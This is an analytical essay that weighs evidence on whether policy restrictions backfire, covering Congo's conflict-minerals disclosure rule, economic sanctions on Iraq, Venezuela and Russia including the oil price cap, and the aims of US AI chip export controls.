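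Baik and colleagues (2024) reached the conclusion most favourable to the disclosure rule. They found that after companies began filing disclosures in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of 3T mines and more likely in territories with an average number of gold mines. They also estimated that the rule had reduced conflict across Congo and its neighbours as a whole.

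GAO examined the neighbouring countries separately, using a method called synthetic control. For each of eight neighbours, its economists blended data from other poor countries into an artificial country that resembled the real one before 2010, then compared violence in the two over the next five years. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they did the same for countries that the law did not cover. The gaps for Congo's neighbours were not unusual by comparison, so the rule probably had no effect on violence there. Because the method compares whole countries, however, it could easily miss a modest change in a single mining district.

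### Why the studies disagree

Baik and colleagues' choice of starting date explains much of the difference between their results and those of the other studies. They treated 2014 as the start of the rule and used data from 2010 to 2019, so nearly all of their "before" period falls after Congress had passed the law and buyers had begun to leave.

Suppose violence near tin mines was at 100 before the law, rose to 160 during the boycott, and fell to 130 once companies were filing disclosures. A study that starts in 2010 would report that the law increased violence, while one that starts in 2014 would report a fall of 19%. Both would be correct, but a test for backfire has to compare the law with having no law, and only the first study does that. Starting in 2014 is better for testing whether disclosure improved on the boycott that came before it.

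Rockmore and colleagues defend the earlier date by pointing out that violence in treated territories rose above the level elsewhere after July 2010 and did not visibly jump in 2014. The rise after July 2010 is persuasive evidence, but the lack of a visible jump in 2014 doesn't refute Baik and colleagues, because a fall in violence near 3T mines and a rise near gold mines could cancel out in the average.

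Independent evidence also suggests that conditions at 3T mines improved. The State Department reported in 2017 that tracing schemes had reduced the presence of armed groups at these mines but had not reduced conflict around gold. An expert GAO interviewed credited some of the improvement to industrial mining companies, which bring their own security. The studies leave out industrial mines, so they can't separate the effect of tracing from the effect of these companies' security.

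The size of the estimated effects also depended on which mines surveyors had visited. Surveyors compiled the original list of 659 mines between 2008 and 2010 and probably reached the more accessible ones first, where buyers and officials could also most easily enforce a boycott. When Stoop and colleagues switched to the larger map and kept the years the same, the estimated increase in looting fell from 127% to 89%, while the increase in battles grew from 34% to 42%. The early studies were still right about the direction of the effects.

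With a larger map, the number of mines may partly result from the violence it is supposed to explain, because violence could have stopped surveyors from reaching some mines or affected where new ones opened. Stoop and colleagues believed that all the mines on their map had existed since before 2004. The surveyors later told Rockmore and colleagues that most, but not all, had been operating before 2008. To reduce the possible influence of violence on the map, GAO repeated its analysis using only mines that surveyors had visited before 2011. The estimated effect of each gold mine became about six times as large, but the effect on a whole territory changed much less because the older map has far fewer mines per territory.

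The reporting of violence also changed. The Kivu Security Tracker, a monitoring project that began in 2017, was the only source for 6% of the violent events that ACLED recorded in eastern Congo that year and 38% in 2018. If the other sources had recorded the same number of events in both years, the tracker alone would have increased the total by about half. The Kivus are in the treated group, so researchers could easily mistake better reporting there for an effect of the law.

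This doesn't affect the results of Stoop and colleagues, whose data end in 2015, but it may affect those of Baik and colleagues, whose data run to 2019. GAO checked for it by removing every event that only the tracker had reported and, separately, by ending the analysis in 2016. The association with gold mines remained both times. GAO's preferred measure, whether a month had any violence, is also less sensitive to extra reports than a count of events.

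### The SEC's objections

The SEC objected to a draft of GAO's report, arguing that GAO was blaming the SEC's rule for the effects of an act of Congress. GAO replied that Congress had told it to assess the rule, and that companies and governments had started reacting to the rule's expected requirements as soon as the act passed.

That is a good reason to start the analysis in 2010, but the SEC has a point about the wording, because the boycott and Kabila's mining ban both began before it had finished its rule. The distinction hardly matters for Congress, which is responsible for the whole sequence. It matters more for predicting what would happen if companies stopped filing disclosures now, since ending the filings would not undo the boycott.

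The SEC also called the statistical analysis flawed and said that the auditors had inferred causes improperly. In response, the auditors changed how they defined the treated territories, published their equations and added further checks. They also replaced claims about what the rule caused with claims about what it was "associated with", but they still wrote in a heading of the final report that the rule "likely contributed to" spreading violence.

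The SEC then listed other events that could explain the results. One was a rebel offensive in 2008 and 2009, which GAO dismissed because it came before the law. If anything, extra violence before 2010 would make the law look better. Another was the surge in violence from 2017, which can't explain the results that use only earlier data. One of the groups behind the surge, CODECO, operated in Ituri. Most of Ituri is in the comparison group, so CODECO's attacks would tend to hide an increase in violence in the treated territories.

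GAO was less convincing about events that coincided with the law. The accounting researcher Christensen had noted in 2022 that, around then, American diplomacy in the region increased and Congo adopted a regional system for certifying minerals. GAO said its estimates covered the rule's overall effect, including the responses of governments and companies. This reasoning holds for the boycott, and probably for Kabila's ban, but only to the extent that the law caused them.

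M23's first rebellion, in 2012 and 2013, grew out of a dispute over a 2009 peace treaty. It took place in North Kivu, where every territory is in the treated group, so a difference-in-differences estimate would include its violence in the effect of the law. That could have inflated the average increases in the early studies, but it is less likely to explain extra violence in the territories with the most gold mines.

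GAO had a stronger answer on the quality of the data. The main alternative to ACLED leaves out violence in which nobody dies, so it misses most rapes and forced recruitment. The auditors also cited a 2020 study by Sanchez de la Sierra, who compared ACLED's records with what villagers in eastern Congo remembered. The two matched closely for 2008 and 2009, but ACLED recorded too little violence in 2010 and 2011. Underreporting after the law passed would tend to hide an increase in violence.

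Finally, the SEC complained that the report left out research with different conclusions. GAO had cited Baik and colleagues' results for gold and 3T mines in a footnote, but had rejected their overall estimate of a reduction because it combined Congo with its neighbours and used no data from before the law. SEC officials told the auditors that the agency had never studied whether the rule promoted peace, because its job was to write and administer the rule.

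### Which findings survive every design

Every study found more violence where there was more gold. The result holds for starting dates of 2010 and 2014, for the small and large maps of mines, and for data ending between 2012 and 2022. A few of GAO's alternative models, including a simple count of violent events, did not show the pattern.

No study with data from before the law found that violence fell overall. Only Baik and colleagues estimate an overall reduction.

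The law's effect on violence across the whole treated area is less certain. The increase is clear in the data up to 2012 and weaker in the data up to 2015. For the period up to 2022, GAO found no statistically significant increase apart from the one linked to gold mines, and concluded that violence had not become more frequent overall. But it estimated a rise of 6 percentage points for a treated territory with no mines, with a plausible range from about −1 to +13. Those numbers are compatible with no effect, but they fit an increase better than a decrease.

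The results for the number of violent events look similar. Rockmore and colleagues write that the law did not significantly increase the number of events, but in their main model the rate is 2.5 times as high, a result they mark as significant in their table. The estimate is smaller in most of their checks, and it is not significant when they use data only up to 2016.

Section 1502 probably did backfire, at least in its first few years. The increase around gold mines was large, and nobody has found a large enough reduction elsewhere to offset it. The exact percentages are much less reliable. The two studies used different territories and different lists of mines, so the rise from 44% to 102% for battles doesn't mean that the law's effect more than doubled between 2015 and 2022.

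Estimates for 3T mines range from no clear effect to a reduction, depending on the study design. None extends past 2022, because the Kivu Security Tracker stopped reporting in 2023. In December 2023, UN experts reported that checks on the origin of 3T minerals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, so any earlier improvement there may not have lasted.

### Infant deaths

The boycott also took income from families who had never been near an armed group. *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) examined whether more of these families' children died as a result. It studied 7,697 infants born between 2007 and 2012, using a survey in which mothers listed their children's births and deaths.

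The treated villages were within 20 kilometres of a 3T mine and inside the area that the boycott targeted. The researchers compared them with villages near 3T mines outside that area, to remove the effect of world mineral prices. They also compared them with villages inside the area but farther from the mines, to remove the effect of anything that struck the whole area, such as a war. They estimate that the law increased deaths in the first year of life from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births:

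(146 − 60) / 60 ≈ 143%

By coincidence, Parker and Vadheim reported the same percentage for looting. Both figures are genuine, but they measure different outcomes, so quoting "143%" without naming the outcome is ambiguous.

Several details suggest that lost income caused the additional deaths. Deaths rose even near 3T mines that armed groups had not controlled, but showed no sign of rising near gold mines, where work continued. Mothers near the affected mines also appear to have obtained fewer health goods, such as bed nets. Parker and colleagues calculated that to offset the infant deaths it caused, the law would have had to prevent 116 violent events near an infant's village in the first year of life. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants lived in places with that much violence.

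The estimate may still be too high because of displacement. As tin exports from the boycotted area fell, exports rose from Katanga, which lay mostly outside the area and supplied some of the comparison villages. Infant deaths fell near 3T mines outside the area, which Parker and colleagues attribute to rising world prices. But if some of this improvement came from business that the boycott had diverted, the law was helping the comparison group, and the estimate would overstate the harm to the treated villages. Displacement is unlikely to account for the whole estimated increase, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figure.

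Strictly speaking, the infant deaths are a side effect, because the law was meant to reduce violence. They would count as backfire only if the law's purpose were the welfare of Congolese civilians in general, which is how many of its supporters described it.

### How trade responded

Researchers who study exports have had the same difficulty with comparison groups. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports* (2025) describes how Congo went from selling tin to a varied set of buyers, led by China, to depending almost entirely on certified smelters in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. That starting point is open to question, since in other accounts one Malaysian smelter bought most of eastern Congo's tin before the boycott. After the rule took effect, exports through certified channels surged, but demand no longer responded measurably to price. One interpretation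 is that buyers had come to care more about certification than about getting a lower price.

A change of buyers does not show that armed groups lost their income. *Price Responses of Rwandan Tungsten Exports under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2026) cites Hanai's (2021) argument that the rules changed how companies and armed groups behaved but left the links between minerals and conflict in place.

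The shift also rules out comparing Malaysia's purchases with China's before and after the law as a test of its effect. If Malaysian smelters gained 40 shipments that would otherwise have gone to China, the difference-in-differences estimate would be a gain of 80, even though Congo had exported no more tin than before.

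## Tracing where trade and harm move: economic sanctions

Economic sanctions restrict trade or finance with a country, company or person, usually to change what a government does. Governments have used them for much longer than mineral disclosure rules, so researchers have had more chances to track what happens to trade and civilians. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) reports that the United States, the EU or the UN had sanctions on 25% of all countries between 2010 and 2022, compared with 8% in the 1960s.

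Civilian deaths caused by sanctions against a government are a side effect. The sanctions backfire if they worsen the conduct they target, for example by giving the government more money or a firmer hold on power. People argue about side effects and backfiring at the same time, and in the most famous case much of the evidence was false.

### The child deaths in Iraq

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and kept them after the 1991 Gulf War to make Iraq destroy its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq imported roughly 70% of its food and paid for it with oil exports, which the sanctions restricted, so it was reasonable to fear that children would die. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compare the surveys conducted to find out whether they did.

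| Survey | Who ran it | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | International Study Team, a group of researchers | 43 before 1991, 128 in the first eight months of 1991 |
| 1995, Baghdad only | UN food agency, with Iraqi government field staff | 33 before sanctions, 245 after |
| 1999, centre and south | Unicef, with Iraqi government field staff | 59 in 1990, 116 in 1991, 142 by 1998 |
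| 2004, 2006 and 2011 | UN agencies and Iraqi ministries, after Saddam's fall | about 40 in 1995–2000, with only a slight rise in 1991 |

The 1995 survey led to an estimate that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. Interviewers returned to the same mothers in 1996 and 1997, this time with foreign supervisors. They could not confirm many of the reported deaths, and some turned out to be miscarriages or stillbirths. The correction got much less attention than the estimate.

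The 1999 survey looked far more reliable. It covered 24,000 households in the centre and south, and a panel of independent experts found no problems with it. Unicef announced that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s.

Unicef had also surveyed 14,000 households in the Kurdish north, which Saddam's government no longer controlled. Mortality there fell back to 68 per 1,000 by 1993, while it stayed high in the south. Unicef supervised the northern survey directly, but Saddam's government supplied the interviewers in the south. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two regions would therefore have counted any falsification in the south as an effect of living under his government and the sanctions.

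Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the government rigged the survey to get the sanctions lifted. They suggest this could have happened during the interviews or when staff entered the data, though nobody has shown how it was done. They base their conclusion on the agreement between the three later surveys. Mothers do forget or leave out some deaths, but they would have had to omit almost 70% of them in all three surveys to turn a true rate of about 130 into a reported 40.

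GICJ's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, an advocacy group's reply, rejects this conclusion and recalls that Iraqis held funeral processions for children almost every day. Children would have died daily under either estimate of child mortality. Tony Blair told Britain's Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that a rate of 130 per 1,000 had meant about 90,000 deaths a year, which implies about 690,000 births. At 40 per 1,000, Iraq would still have lost about 28,000 young children a year, or 76 a day.

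The flat child mortality rate in Iraq does not show that the sanctions were harmless. Mortality was falling in neighbouring countries, so a flat rate could hide deaths that a normal decline would have prevented. But Iraq's progress had already slowed in the early 1980s, long before the sanctions. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one inquiry's estimate of no more than 68,000 excess deaths between 1991 and 1996. Estimates based on the 1999 survey ranged from 380,000 to 480,000 for a slightly longer period.

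Opponents of the 2003 invasion cited the false figures as a warning about what war would do to children, and Blair cited them as proof that removing Saddam had saved lives. In 2009, the UN quietly raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for 2000–2005 from 57 years to 70.

### Estimating deaths across 152 countries

Rodríguez and colleagues' study, published in *The Lancet Global Health*, uses UN mortality estimates for 1971 to 2021, so its data include that correction for Iraq. It compares death rates in countries before, during and after sanctions with rates elsewhere, giving more weight to unsanctioned countries that resemble the sanctioned ones. It also adjusts for income, schooling, democracy, war and other factors.

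The largest effect was on children under five, whose death rate was about 8.8% higher under sanctions. The researchers turned such percentages into numbers of deaths by working backwards. If a sanctioned country had 10,000 deaths in this age group, the estimated number without sanctions would be:

10,000 / 1.088 ≈ 9,190

The study would attribute the other 810 to sanctions. Across all ages and countries, Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that unilateral sanctions, meaning US or EU sanctions imposed without the UN, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a plausible range of about 368,000 to 761,000. The central figure is about five times the number of people killed in battle each year, but only 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries.

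Nobody counted these deaths individually, which is easy to forget when people repeat the total. The Transnational's *What Mearsheimer Gets Right — and Wrong — About 38 Million Sanctions Deaths* (2026) corrects the political scientist John Mearsheimer for attributing a long-run total to the United States alone, when the study also covered the EU. However, the article gives the wrong year for the study.

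The main difficulty is that governments impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble. A coup or a crackdown can bring both sanctions and a failing health service. One answer from Rodríguez and colleagues is that death rates in sanctioned countries were not unusual in the three years before sanctions began. Infant mortality was about 6% higher in the first three years of economic sanctions, 9% higher in the next three, and 11% higher after that. The normal death rates beforehand make it unlikely that rising mortality led to the sanctions, but they can't rule out a crisis that started at the same time.

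Their second answer uses votes in the UN General Assembly. The United States and the EU seldom sanction countries that vote as they do, so a country's voting record affects its chance of being sanctioned. If voting affects mortality only through sanctions, researchers can use it to isolate their effect. But governments that vote against the West may also receive less Western aid or investment. For unilateral sanctions, this method showed a clear effect only among newborns and infants. But the total of 564,258 covers people up to age 80 and comes from the simpler comparison.

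The study found no statistically clear effect for UN sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues warn against concluding that UN sanctions are harmless, because many of the estimates were positive but imprecise. An earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result, estimating that UN sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years and US sanctions by less than half as much. The evidence that sanctions can cause deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence about which kind causes the most.

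Iran is a useful test because it has been under heavy sanctions for so long. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, notes that Iranian life expectancy shows no clear break when sanctions changed. This is consistent with the average estimate, since a 3.6% rise in deaths at all ages would reduce life expectancy by well under a year and could easily go unnoticed in a national trend. Majdzadeh suggests that families and the health system absorbed or delayed much of the harm. A study of 28 Iranian indicators over 20 years found repeated pressure on the supply and cost of medicines, even though many death rates showed no clear effect. Majdzadeh, who helped develop a monitoring tool for the World Health Organization, therefore wants officials to track medicine shortages, delayed purchases and interrupted treatment instead of waiting for deaths.

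### Venezuela and the missing counterfactual

The same researchers have argued for years about sanctions on Venezuela. The United States restricted the government's access to finance in August 2017 and its oil trade in January 2019. Sachs and Weisbrot claimed that the first round killed 40,000 people. They reached this number by attributing a reported 31% rise in mortality from 2017 to 2018 entirely to sanctions. *Impact of the 2017 sanctions on Venezuela* (Bahar, Bustos and colleagues, 2019) challenged the claim because infant mortality and imports of food and medicine had already been getting worse for years.

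Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles extend that argument in *From Collective Punishment to Constraints on Authority* (2026). They calculate that 52% of the fall in GDP between 2013 and 2023, and 98% of the fall in imports, came before the 2017 sanctions. Undernourishment rose from 2.5% to 23.5% of the population by 2017 and then stopped rising.

These numbers settle less than they seem to. If GDP was 100 in 2013, it was 63 in 2017 and about 29 in 2023. Had the economy merely stopped shrinking in 2017, everything that happened afterwards, including sanctions, would account for:

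(63 − 29) / (100 − 29) ≈ 48%

Rodríguez has attributed more than half of Venezuela's economic collapse to sanctions, which requires that GDP would have recovered slightly without them. If GDP would instead have kept falling at its earlier pace, sanctions made little difference. In *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse* (2026), Rodríguez objects that his critics ignore the effect of oil prices, which had crashed before 2017 and then recovered. He adds in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis* (2026) that their projections imply that GDP would have fallen 98% without sanctions, to $107 a person, or 40% of the level in the world's poorest country.

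He is right that a collapse seldom continues at a constant rate, and Santos and colleagues are right that other events hit the economy at almost the same time, including a military takeover of the state oil company and, in 2019, huge blackouts. The 40,000 figure accounts for neither point and should be given no weight.

Sanctions can also move people, and in Venezuela this might have made them backfire. Santos and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Idrobo, who argued that sanctions helped President Nicolás Maduro stay in power by driving his opponents abroad. Using social security records, Idrobo found that departures after 2017 were highest in areas that had supported the opposition. But the records are yearly and show only that someone left formal work. In 2017 the government also repressed mass protests and took over the powers of the elected legislature, which would have given Maduro's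 opponents another reason to leave.

### Sanctions designed to spare civilians

Stanford CISAC's *Academics Can Aid Sanctions Design To Minimize Humanitarian Impact* summarises a commentary, published with the Lancet study, in which Gibson and Darmstadt urged scholars to suggest less harmful sanctions. Scholars had done this before, from the late 1990s, when the Swiss, German and Swedish governments brought together academics, bankers and diplomats to design "smart" or targeted sanctions, such as asset freezes and travel bans for leaders or restrictions on a single commodity. Concern about Iraqi children was one of the main reasons for the change, but not all of that concern came from rigged data. Every new UN sanctions regime had been targeted since 1994, which was five years before the Unicef survey.

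In *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions* (2001), Cortright, Lopez and Gerber saw real progress in design and monitoring, but thought that rivalry among the Security Council's permanent members and poor compliance were undermining it. It was harder to tell whether the new sanctions worked. To find out, Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert led the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 40 scholars and officials, which reported its first results in *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012).

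The researchers divided the UN's sanctions on each country into episodes, starting a new one whenever the combination of measures or their main purpose changed. This produced 56 episodes, with more than 280 variables for each. They then judged each episode separately against three purposes:

| Purpose | Effective |
|---|---|
| Coerce: make the target change its behaviour | 13% |
| Constrain: deprive it of money, weapons or other goods | 42% |
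| Signal: mark its conduct as a breach of international norms | 43% |

The overall success rate was 31%. Biersteker and Bergeijk later reported that the Consortium's average had fallen below one in four. Changing a government's mind is therefore the least likely result of sanctions, even if a politician promises it.

Even these rates depend on judgement, because the UN had combined sanctions with other measures in all 56 episodes. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium calls separating out the contribution of sanctions the hardest part of the analysis. It rates diamond sanctions as highly effective, but its cases include the wars in Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia. Campaigners credited the diamond movement with ending these three wars, while Seay argues that they ended for military and diplomatic reasons.

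Targeting sanctions didn't remove their unwanted effects either. The Consortium found more corruption and crime, stronger authoritarian rule, burdens on neighbouring countries, diverted resources and humanitarian harm. Eriksson (2016), in *The unintended consequences of United Nations targeted sanctions*, observes that researchers have studied such effects less than effectiveness. Stronger authoritarian rule is backfire if the sanctions were meant to promote democracy, while hunger is a side effect. A burden on a neighbouring country may be a side effect or displaced trade, and finding out which requires checking what crossed the border.

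### Over-compliance

Some of the harm from sanctions comes from over-compliance, in which banks, insurers and shippers refuse lawful business because they fear breaking the rules or because checking costs more than the business is worth. The electronics companies that stopped buying any minerals from eastern Congo, including those from conflict-free mines, did much the same thing.

Suppose a bank charges 0.5% to transfer money to a sanctioned country and spends $200 checking each payment. Refusing a charity's payment costs the bank almost nothing. If it accepts, it loses money on any transfer below $40,000 and risks a penalty far larger than any fee. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling transactions linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

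An aid worker told Think Global Health that in Syria this meant banks took months to release delayed payments and examined a $50 transfer as closely as one for $1 million. The worker's organisation had spent an extra $100,000 a year for three years just on discussions with banks. Exempting food and medicine from sanctions does not help if no bank will process the payment. Matteo Pinna Pintor, who has studied sanctions and health for the World Health Organization, told the same outlet that after decades of experience, officials can no longer excuse such harm by calling it unintended.

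Over-compliance also doesn't show up in the usual statistics. A government can count the licences it grants and the violations it punishes, but it has no record of a supplier who never replied to an email, so researchers have to ask the people whose orders failed.

### The oil price cap, step by step

The cases so far suggest a short procedure for tracing the effects of a restriction:

1. List what the target can use instead.
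2. Measure the route that the rule does not cover.
3. Identify who bears the cost.
4. Check who produced the data.

The price cap on Russian oil is a good case for tracing where trade and harm move, because its designers expected some displacement. In 2022 the EU planned to stop buying most Russian crude and to bar its companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil for anyone else. Western insurers covered about 90% of the world's ocean shipping, so US officials feared that the second measure would trap a great deal of oil in Russia and raise prices so sharply that Russia might earn more by selling less. The G7 countries, the EU and Australia agreed on a compromise that took effect in December 2022. Their companies could keep shipping and insuring Russian crude, but only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less.

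Suppose that Russia exports 5 million barrels a day and the market price is $80. With no restrictions it earns $400 million a day. A full ban on Western services that cut exports to 3 million barrels would backfire if the price Russia received rose above:

400 / 3 ≈ $133

Under a cap that covers all exports, the oil keeps flowing but Russia earns only $300 million. The weakness is that it can look for ships and insurance elsewhere. If 3 million barrels travel that way and sell for $72, after a discount for the trouble, revenue is:

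3 × 72 + 2 × 60 = $336 million

The cap would still cost Russia $64 million a day, compared with $100 million if nobody avoided it. That is leakage, not backfire.

Russia needed tankers, insurance and buyers from outside the coalition. It used a "shadow fleet" of mostly old ships with obscure owners and doubtful insurance, and sold oil to refineries in India and China. Ten years earlier, the Consortium had listed re-flagged and disguised ships among common methods of evasion. Russian crude could also reach Europe as diesel refined in India. The EU banned imports of such fuel from January 2026.

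The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that poorly insured tankers carried 4.1 million barrels of Russian oil a day in June 2024, up from 2.4 million two years earlier. By the end of 2025, the EU had blacklisted almost 600 ships. Estimates of the shadow fleet's total size vary widely because there is no agreed definition of a shadow tanker, so the volume of oil carried is a better measure than the number of ships.

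The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group in Helsinki, estimated that Russia lost €34 billion of oil revenue in the first year, about 14%. This estimate covers both the price cap and the EU's import ban, which began on the same day and whose effects are hard to separate. Even without the cap, Indian buyers would have demanded a discount on oil that had lost its European market. Some of what Russia lost went to those buyers and to shipowners.

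Coastal countries also took on a risk. In January 2025 the tanker *Eventin* lost power off the German island of Rügen with about 99,000 tonnes of oil on board. No oil leaked, but if an uninsured tanker spills oil, the country whose beaches it pollutes may have to pay for the clean-up.

The countries imposing sanctions also faced costs. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026) compares members of the coalition against Russia with other countries. It estimates that by 2022–2023 prices in the coalition were about 7% higher than they would otherwise have been, but real GDP per person was also about 3% higher, so members did not obviously become poorer. Neither figure isolates the effect of the oil cap, since Russia also cut the supply of gas that Europe had depended on.

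Russia restricted its trade statistics in 2022, and crews on shadow tankers can switch off or falsify their location signals. Sellers also have a reason to report a price below the cap and recover the rest through inflated shipping charges. The two groups whose estimates appear above both want stricter sanctions, and Rodríguez, who worked on the Lancet study, has been an expert witness in Venezuelan litigation. Neither fact makes the findings wrong, but other researchers need to be able to check the calculations. Rodríguez and colleagues put their dataset online, whereas Unicef had not released its 1999 Iraqi data when Dyson and Cetorelli wrote. For Russian oil, Indian customs records offer a partial check, since they show what importers paid and Moscow does not compile them.

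The EU lowered its cap on Russian oil to $47.60 in September 2025 and to $44.10 in February 2026, while the United States stayed at $60. A lower cap reduces what Russia earns on oil that still uses Western services, but it also gives Russia more reason to stop using them. In the example above, if the last 2 million barrels also moved to the shadow fleet and sold for $72, revenue would rise from $336 million a day to $360 million. Russia would still earn less than with no cap, but more than it did before the coalition tightened the rule.

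## Stating what AI chip export controls are for and what would count as backfire

The oil price cap had the clear goal of keeping Russian oil on the market while reducing Russia's income from it. US officials have not settled on a similarly clear goal for AI chip export controls. At different times they have wanted to keep the chips from China's military, slow Chinese AI, hold back Chinese chipmaking and keep the world buying American hardware. The same result can be a success under one of these aims and a failure under another.

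### Where the idea came from

The controls draw on two bodies of research, one about the machines that make chips and one about what chips do for AI.

Khan and Flynn (2020) examined chipmaking equipment in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, drawing on work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had over 90% of the market for this equipment, while China made about 2%. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Khan and Flynn estimated that if the three countries stopped selling China equipment for all but its oldest types of chip, China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% with advanced capacity weighted more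 heavily.

They wanted the United States and its allies to keep selling the chips themselves to China for peaceful commercial use, and to refuse only military and surveillance buyers. Otherwise, Chinese factories would replace the imports. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* likewise recommended keeping China dependent on imported advanced chips.

The other body of research, the scaling work behind Buchanan's argument that compute gave the United States leverage, also provided a reason to restrict chips. In the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalls that this work and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, convinced him and others who were about to join the Biden administration. Selling chips to China would keep it dependent, but would also give Chinese AI companies the computing power that, according to this research, they needed.

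The ban on chip sales therefore went against Khan and Flynn's advice. Officials knew of that advice, since Khan was in the small White House group that worked on the controls from 2021.

Buchanan's account is good evidence that researchers brought these ideas into government. He says that the group arrived with its theory already worked out, persuaded senior officials to listen, and then spent until late 2022 getting agencies to act. But he is proud of the policy, so he has a reason to emphasise his group's foresight. Chivvis (2026), drawing on interviews with officials, describes the Treasury Department's opposing view that China would respond by making its own chips. Research by CSET and a congressional commission on AI, however, indicated that this would be very hard without foreign equipment.

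Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) goes much further, claiming that the 2022 controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Its evidence is officials' past work at CSET and their earlier writing and statements. This shows that people with CSET's views were in a position to shape the rules, but not that CSET directed the rules. Buchanan, who wanted the most aggressive version, says that more senior officials had to balance other concerns.

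### What each round of controls added

The campaign was under way by 2018, when the United States began urging the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. In a September 2022 speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

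Three weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send China chips at least roughly as powerful as Nvidia's A100, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced chips, Americans who helped Chinese factories make them, and parts for supercomputers. It took effect before the public could comment, because BIS considered it urgent.

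BIS applied the controls to all of China because the country deliberately mixes civilian and military research, which makes it hard for a seller to know where a product will end up. Many buyers had avoided all Congolese tin for a similar reason.

The 2022 limit applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area. Buchanan says he would have used this measure from the start. The 2023 revision also extended licensing requirements to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, through which chips might reach China.

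In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need beside them. Buchanan would have restricted this earlier as well.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then extended controls to most of the world. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, RAND researcher Lennart Heim explains that the rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy them. Each remaining country had a cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, although small orders were exempt and companies that met security requirements could import more. The rule also covered the unpublished weights (the learned parameters) of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s could perform that much computation in about two months, so the cap would have restricted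 large projects without preventing them.

Officials were worried about smuggling and about Chinese companies renting chips in places like Malaysia. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also said the rule would "help build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world" (GZERO Media, 2025). Nvidia replied that it would only weaken America's competitiveness. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

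### Four aims and the steps they depend on

One purpose of the controls is to keep the best AI chips from China's military. BIS's 2022 notice refers to nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, battlefield decisions and surveillance. The reasoning is that if Chinese companies cannot buy these chips, the military cannot get them from those companies, and Chinese-made chips are too slow or scarce to replace them, so work on weapons and intelligence suffers.

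Controls may struggle to keep chips from a military because it may need very few. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, put the share of chips going directly to uses like nuclear modelling at 2% or less. Suppose China would have bought a million chips and its military wanted 1% of them, or 10,000. Controls that stopped 90% of the chips would still let in 100,000, ten times what the military wanted.

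Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the White House, largely concedes this in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says language models were a big focus in 2022, but nuclear modelling was the easiest reason to explain, even though export controls would not have much effect on it. Chhabra, who now works for the AI company Anthropic, expects China's military to rely on the same AI services as Chinese businesses. If he is right, slowing the military's AI means slowing Chinese AI in general.

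**Slowing Chinese frontier AI.** McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes the goal of the controls as maximising America's advantage by making it harder for China to develop and run AI models at scale. With less computing power, Chinese companies would train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, and so fall further behind. This assumes they don't find ways to get more out of the computing power they have.

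Whether the controls have backfired also depends on how a "lead" is measured. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 20, and some years later they have 300 and 90. The American lead has grown from 80 units to 210, but the ratio has fallen from 5 to 3.3. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argues in AI Frontiers that officials should try to keep total American computing power ahead of China's, whereas current rules are meant to keep China's chips a generation behind.

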